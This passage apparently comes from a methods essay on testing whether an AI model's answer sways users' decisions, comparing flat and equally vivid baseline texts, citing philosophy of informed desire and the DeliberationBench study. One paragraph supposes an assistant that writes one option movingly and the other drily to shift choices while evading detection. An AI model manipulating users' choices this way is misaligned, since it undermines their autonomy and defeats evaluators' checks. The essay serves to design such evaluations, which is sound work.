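Giving readers more time is unlikely to have the same effect. Philips and colleagues told about half their students to choose as fast as they could and the rest to take their time. In both groups, about 61 per cent made choices about side effects that best fitted a rule based on feelings alone. The problem seems to be what people pay attention to, and a pictograph makes the odds easy to notice.

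The simplest place to put the pictographs is in the scenario that all readers see first. But real users don't get pictographs with the assistant's answer, so if pictographs dampen the effect of a frightening scene, the test will understate how much the answer sways users. A tester with enough readers can run the comparison both with and without pictographs.

A pictograph also needs a probability, and often nobody knows the chance that a particular mother will fall. An invented figure would add false information to every version. Sunstein points out that focusing on the worst case may be reasonable when people can't assign probabilities, so a strong reaction to the possible fall isn't always a mistake.

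### Which rule suits which case

Equal intensity suits options whose outcomes are about equally grave and equally likely, as in the original job and parent texts. If the likelihoods are similar but one outcome is much graver, the tester should write both texts with equal craft and let readers' feelings differ. Deliberately scaling intensity to severity is defensible only when the people facing the choice rate the severity themselves and broadly agree.

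Choosing stories in proportion to how often each outcome occurs suits decisions that many people have already made, where the outcomes are known and neither very rare nor nearly universal. It suits a choice between two common operations, but not a choice between a new city and one's own mother.

When a harm is both grave and rare, such as a 1 per cent chance of a serious fall, the tester should match the quality of the writing across options, show the odds in a pictograph if they are known, and add a version that states the harm in one plain sentence. If choices change a great deal when that sentence replaces the scene of the fall, the result depends on dramatising an unlikely harm, and the matched text shouldn't serve as the only baseline.

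## Whether equal vividness is a fairer baseline than a flat rendering

Whether a matched text is a fairer baseline than a flat one depends on what "fair" means. A tester might mean impartiality (the text favours no option), accuracy (readers correctly grasp what each option would be like) or endorsement (readers make a choice they would stand by on reflection). A text can meet one of these standards and fail another. "You could move or you could stay" is impartial but tells the reader nothing about what either option would be like. An accurate and moving account of both lives might lead to a choice that the reader attributes, a day later, to the mood the account left.

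Testers can't tell from choices alone which baseline is impartial. An even split doesn't prove that a baseline is impartial, because one option may suit most readers better. Among the Philadelphia jurors, 58 per cent chose bypass surgery after reading statistics, and 30 to 44 per cent chose it after also reading patients' stories. The presentation probably mattered, but the figures don't show which jurors chose under fairer conditions. Testers can only check that both descriptions followed the same rules.

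### The case for flat text and the case against it

A flat text takes fewer decisions to write. To turn "you would live alone" into a scene, the writer of the sample texts had to choose a dark apartment over a lit one, and soup from the pan over a takeaway on the sofa. Any of these choices could bias the text, and none can be settled from the list of facts. A sceptic can check a flat sentence against the list in seconds but needs a panel of raters to check a detail like the soup.

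Flat texts should also be easier to reproduce, since two testers working from the same list should write more similar flat texts than vivid ones. A tester can check this by having several people write both kinds of text and comparing how much readers' choices vary between writers for each kind.

The writer of a flat text still has to decide whether the mother "needs help at home" or "has ongoing care needs", and which figures to set side by side. In an experiment Schwartz describes, some people learned that their lifetime risk of causing a car accident was 60 per cent and the average 80, and others that their risk was 30 per cent and the average 10. Those with the 60 per cent risk judged themselves the safer drivers. Similarly, a 20 per cent pay rise could seem small to a user who reads that most people who move get 30. Plain prose isn't free of imagery either, since students rated Smith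 and Shaffer's pallid message 6.40 out of 9 for vividness.

The main argument against flat text, raised at the start, is that it conveys a salary better than a family tie. A reader has to imagine the mother's suppers to give them much weight. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that belief alone often fails to produce desire. In his example, from *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (1999), someone rightly believes friends who say that opera would enrich his life, but has no wish to go because he has never experienced any. With flat text, readers have to choose on belief alone, which favours options whose merits are easy to count.

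In the example, that option is usually the job, but not always. A real user knows their mother's kitchen but not the new city, so with flat text they could imagine the move less well and favour staying. People in an experiment only imagine being the user and have no memories of either place. The same flat text could therefore favour the job in the experiment but favour staying among the assistant's users.

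Matched text has its own accuracy problem. It describes one evening out of the hundreds in the user's first year away, and the user might spend most of the others with new friends. A reader who clearly pictures an unusual evening may understand the move less well than a reader who pictures nothing. Matched text can also give a rare and terrible harm too much weight.

### What a fully informed person would want

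Several philosophers have argued that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want with full information. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one a person would prefer when fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick required "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to get what one wants.

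Richard Brandt turned this into a procedure in 1979. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated exposure to the relevant information, presented at the right time and in an "ideally vivid" way. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt ruled out the influence of someone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because each could bring in values from outside. The rules for matched texts resemble this procedure because they require sensory detail and exclude loaded words.

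Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of the user would want for the actual user, who knows much less, rather than what the informed version would want for themselves. Someone who knew a city by heart would not want a map, but would want a newcomer to have one.

All these views count against flat text, because it supplies the intellectual half of Sidgwick's forecast but little of the emotional half. They also count against one-sided vividness, because it gives a fuller forecast of one option than of the other. Matched vividness fits them best, provided its scenes are true to life.

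Critics replied that there is no single way to inform someone fully. *Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman, 1988) argues that the same facts can affect a person's desires differently depending on how they are presented. "Ideally vivid" doesn't specify whether the user should see the supper from the doorway or from the mother's chair, and the two views might lead to different choices. Don Loeb added in 1995 that judgements can change as people learn more. What someone wants may then depend on the order in which they learn the facts and on when they stop.

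Connie Rosati's objections concern the person who receives the information. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, explains that an informed self would need empathy to understand how a person's behaviour affects others. A user with little empathy might have no reason to care what this more empathetic self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order what an imaginary chocolate lover would.

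Rosati also argues that some choices change the chooser. Eating peach ice cream instead of liquorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but a life spent attending to others calls for different sensibilities from a life spent ignoring them. She doubts anyone could fully appreciate both lives and still have a settled character from which to prefer one. Five years of caring for a parent, or living far away, could change the user in this way.

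Sobel had been a critic too. His *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) considered two ways of acquainting one person with many possible lives. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* calls them the serial and amnesia versions. In the serial version, the person remembers each life while living the next, which spoils some experiences. Someone who remembers earlier kisses, for example, can't experience a first kiss as a person who has never kissed anyone would. In the amnesia version, the person forgets each life before the next one starts, which keeps the experiences fresh but produces separate verdicts that may conflict. Testers face a similar dilemma, because people who read both versions remember the first while reading the second, and people who read only one can't compare them.

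David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks desires make things good for us should correct those desires at all. We replace a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time. If its reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel replies that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it, not as it really is. He compares the correction to a careful ice cream tasting, in which people cleanse their palates, are equally hungry and try the flavours in varying order. People can take these precautions without assuming that one flavour is better, and a tester who settles on a template before writing about either option takes the same kind of precaution.

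Other replies lower the standard. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know, and that Rosati might accept a theory based on what a person can know. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise defends preferences based on accurate but incomplete information. Gwern argues that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no ethical system can provide. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by including people's ideals about who they want to become in their existing motives.

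These replies support the view that better information usually leads to better choices, but they don't answer Velleman's objection. Even modest information has to be presented in some form, and many vivid texts could meet the lower standard equally well. This doesn't favour flat text, because plain language is also a way of presenting facts. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts more generally that what an idealised self would value is a privileged standard, unless some strong empirical assumptions hold.

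The debate therefore gives a reason to make both options vivid, but it doesn't identify any particular vivid text as neutral. It also suggests a limit on how moving the text should be. Rosati includes freedom from emotional distress among the good ordinary conditions for judging one's interests, and matched texts that left readers in tears would fail that condition for both options.

### Using both baselines

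If neither baseline is neutral, the tester can use both and report how much the results differ. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have a similar rule for people whose choices vary with the presentation. As Fumagalli describes it, one option counts as unambiguously better for a person only if that person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice changes with the presentation, the rule leaves open which option is better, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake.

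For groups of readers, the rule would be that an answer tilts the choice only if its result falls outside the range between the flat and vivid baselines by more than chance could explain. The distance from that result to the nearer baseline is then the part of the tilt that doesn't depend on which baseline the tester prefers. In this invented example, 58 per cent choose the job when both options are flat and 44 per cent do when both are vivid, so an answer would count as tilting the choice only if the share choosing the job were above 58 per cent or below 44 per cent by more than chance could explain.

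| Choose the job after the assistant's answer | Difference from flat | Difference from matched | Tilt whichever baseline is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +12 | +26 | At least 12 points towards the job |
| 46% | −12 | +2 | None established |
| 35% | −23 | −9 | At least 9 points towards the parent |

The 46 per cent result is hard to judge because the assistant pushed readers towards the parent relative to the flat baseline but had almost no effect relative to the matched one. Giving no verdict is honest, but it would let an assistant describe the supper movingly and the job in one dry line, lower the job's share from 58 to 46 per cent, and stay inside the range.

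As with the earlier 50, 62, 50 pattern, the tester must also measure how vividly the answer describes each option. If both descriptions are about as vivid as the matched text, the tester should use the matched baseline. If only the supper is vivid, the treatment is uneven even if the result falls inside the range. To detect uneven treatment, the tester needs a baseline with the same overall vividness as the answer, but it doesn't have to be neutral. The tester needs a neutral standard only when asking whether vivid writing served the user better than plain writing would have.

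Agreement between the baselines is stronger evidence than a result from either one, but it is evidence about groups. Shares can be similar even when people switch in opposite directions, as in the avatar study. In the example, from 14 to 98 in every 100 readers might choose differently after the other version. The figure is 14 if everyone who changes moves towards the parent, and 98 if nearly everyone reverses their choice.

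A choice that stays the same under both versions can also reflect stubbornness rather than wisdom. Sennett objects that Brandt has to call a compulsive eater's desire rational if it survives full awareness of the dangers. A user who would stay because of guilt, whatever they read, would also pass the test with two baselines. The test shows only that the choice didn't depend on which of the two texts the person read.

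### Outside standards

When the two baselines lead to different conclusions, the tester can look for evidence beyond the two texts. Factual mistakes are an easy place to start. After readers have chosen, the tester can ask them how large the pay rise is and how often the mother would have company. If readers of one version get more of these facts wrong, their choices deserve less weight.

A tester could also ask readers to predict what each life would be like and compare their predictions with reports from people who have lived it. Sobel observes that visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, because people with similar tastes and more experience are useful guides. The tester could ask people who moved for work while a parent was ailing how many evenings a week they felt lonely in the first year. Suppose they report two on average, readers of the flat text predict one, and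 readers of the matched text predict four. The flat text then gave a more accurate impression of loneliness, though its impression of pride in the work or worry about the parent may have been less accurate.

Balanced deliberation is a more ambitious standard. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses it to judge how AI models influence political views without first deciding which views are right. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and give their opinions again. The researchers took results on 65 policy proposals from four American polls and recruited 4,088 Americans. Most of these participants discussed one of the same topics with one of six AI models, while a control group talked with a model about travel.

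Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction after the AI conversations as they had after deliberation, both on American political issues (*p* = 0.02) and on how chatbots should behave (*p* = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern. But the difference between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale after deliberation, while it grew by a non-significant 0.03 points after the AI conversations. Two kinds of influence can therefore move average opinions in similar directions and still affect people differently.

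For the job-or-parent case, a tester could gather people who face similar decisions and let them question someone who moved and someone who stayed. If 56 per cent then chose the job, the flat baseline (58 per cent) would look fairer than the matched baseline (44 per cent). But the organisers would first have to choose between plain and vivid language for the briefing materials, which is the original problem again. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into such materials and that nobody can make that choice from a neutral position. Participants might also side with whichever speaker told the better story.

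Their evidence is also a pattern across many proposals, which can hold even if deliberation misleads people about a few of them. The tester, however, has to settle a single decision. Strangers also can't decide how much this mother matters to this user. In *Full Information and Ideal Deliberation*, Tiberius (1997) uses the choice to take in parents who need care as an example of when we try to judge what would be best for us. A panel can bring up considerations the user has missed, but the user has to weigh them.

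Judging the versions by how satisfied people are after living with their choice would require a large randomized experiment. The tester would have to randomly assign users facing a real decision about an ailing parent to the flat or the matched version, then ask all of them a year later how satisfied they are. Comparing people who moved with people who stayed wouldn't be enough, because different kinds of people make each choice. Suppose the matched version leads 14 in 100 users to stay instead of move, and each of them ends up 1 point more satisfied on a scale from 0 to 10. The group averages then differ by only 0.14 points. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the earlier sample-size formula, with a variance of 4 instead of 0.25, gives 3,200 people per version.

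Even then, Rosati's point that choices can change the chooser would complicate the result. People who move may come to value independence, and people who stay may come to value closeness, so both groups could be satisfied with their choice by standards it had produced.

Asking readers themselves is quicker and bears most directly on endorsement. After readers choose, the tester shows them the other version and asks whether they want to change their minds. Half start with the flat text and half with the matched one. If 50 per cent of one group and 51 per cent of the other end up choosing the job, the order made little difference, and a share near 50 per cent can reasonably be taken as what readers endorse. If the groups end at 57 and 45 per cent, most people have kept the choice they made after the first version, and the test hasn't settled which choice readers endorse.

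Fumagalli cites experiments in which people who had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A were willing to revise their choices once they noticed the inconsistency. But most people accept that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, and readers have no comparable rule for deciding whether to trust the scene or the summary. Reading order also matters, because a flat text can't remove the images left by a vivid one. Agreement near the matched share may therefore show only that the radio and the soup were hard to forget. Asking again some weeks later would help show whether the choice outlasts the images.
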